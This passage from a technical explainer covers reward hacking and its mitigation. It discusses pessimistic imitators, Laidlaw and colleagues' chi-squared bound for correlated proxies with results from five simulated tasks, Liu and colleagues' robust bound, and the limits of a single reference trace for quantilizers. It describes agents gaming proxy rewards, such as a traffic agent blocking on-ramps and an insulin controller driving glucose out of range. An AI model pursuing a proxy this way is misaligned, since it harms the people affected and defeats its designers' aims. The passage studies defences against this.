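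Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible hypotheses about the demonstrator assigns. Suppose one hypothesis gives "right" 0.9, "up" 0.1 and "into the pond" 0, while another gives 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The imitator uses 0.7, 0.1 and 0, and with the remaining probability of 0.2 it asks a person for help. If the true description of the demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates an action's probability, so any agent within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrator. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model, and the agent needs a person available to help it.

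### Penalising unfamiliar states

Small changes in an agent's actions can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) describes a controller for diabetes patients that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, and as a result the patients' glucose levels drift far outside the healthy range. The paper therefore compares policies by their occupancy measures (time spent on each state-action pair) instead of by their actions alone.

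They also use the reference policy to define reward hacking, a term often used loosely for earning reward in unintended ways. A reward function is a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes while people drive normally. An agent that maximised average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left other drivers stuck.

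Let $P$ be the agent's improvement over the reference policy in proxy reward and $G$ its improvement in true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right), \qquad \chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\left[\frac{d(s,a)}{d_0(s,a)} - 1\right],$$

where $d$ and $d_0$ are the occupancy measures of the agent and the reference policy. If the agent spends all its time on pairs that took up half of the reference policy's time, doubling each one's share, $\chi^2$ is 1. With $r = 0.8$, the agent is then certain to beat the reference policy if $P$ is above 0.6. With $r = 0.4$, it needs more than 0.92.

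This chi-squared divergence penalises rare behaviour much more heavily than KL. If an agent spends half its time on something the reference policy does a millionth of the time, the KL divergence is about 6 nats, while the square root of $\chi^2$ is about 500.

The table shows the true reward agents earned in five simulated tasks (higher is better). For each penalty, it gives the median of five training runs at the best weight tried.

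| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on state-action pairs | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
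| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every agent without a penalty ended up worse than the reference policy. The chi-squared penalty helped most with insulin, where it recovered most of the possible improvement while the KL penalty recovered none. For single chatbot answers, penalising actions is equivalent to penalising visited states, so the small difference there comes only from the type of divergence. These results overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best weights by measuring true reward, which a developer would not have.

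Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train an agent against the worst true reward that is consistent with the correlation. Their bound is

$$G \ge rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

Algebra shows that this bound is above zero for exactly the same agents as Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, so it doesn't guarantee improvement for any more of them. But it does limit the possible loss more tightly. With $r = 0.4$, $\chi^2 = 1$ and $P = 0.7$, this limit falls from 0.54 standard deviations to 0.37. In five environments, Liu and colleagues' agents had better worst-case returns than agents trained with the earlier method. This is encouraging but unsurprising, since they trained their agents for the worst case.

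Neither bound applies if the agent visits state-action pairs that the reference policy never visits. The correlation does not limit the true reward there, so the worst case can be arbitrarily bad.

### Why one trace is not enough

Quantilizers and both kinds of penalty require data on how often the demonstrator does different things, but a single reference trace shows only one thing the demonstrator did once. If the robot treats the slow trace as the owner's entire behaviour, the top tenth of that behaviour is the slow trace again, and any other route has an infinite divergence from it. The robot can then only copy the recording, even if another route would earn more reward.

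The correlation is even more misleading. The slow trace never touches the flowers, so the garden's reward function matches the owner's wishes at every recorded step, however much the owner values the flowers. The correlation is therefore $r = 1$, and Laidlaw and colleagues' formula sets the penalty weight to zero. A designer who overlooked the condition about unvisited states would conclude that the robot needs no penalty.

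One harmless run is also weak evidence of how often the demonstrator causes harm. An owner who flattens the flowers in 95% of runs would still have a 5% chance of sparing them in the recorded one. About 300 independent harmless runs are needed for 95% confidence that the owner's rate of harm is below 1%. Even if the rate is just below 1%, a 0.1-quantilizer based on that owner's behaviour could cause harm in nearly 10% of its runs.

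A designer can create a distribution by adding random moves to the trace or by fuzzing it, but the program that makes the variants then determines which departures count as normal. In the earlier example, one of the three fuzzed variants of the slow trace goes along row 2, one goes across the flowers and one goes into the pond. If each is equally likely, a quantilizer that picks from the best third drives over the flowers every time. Its harm is still at most three times the average of the variants, but that average includes a run into the pond that the owner never made.
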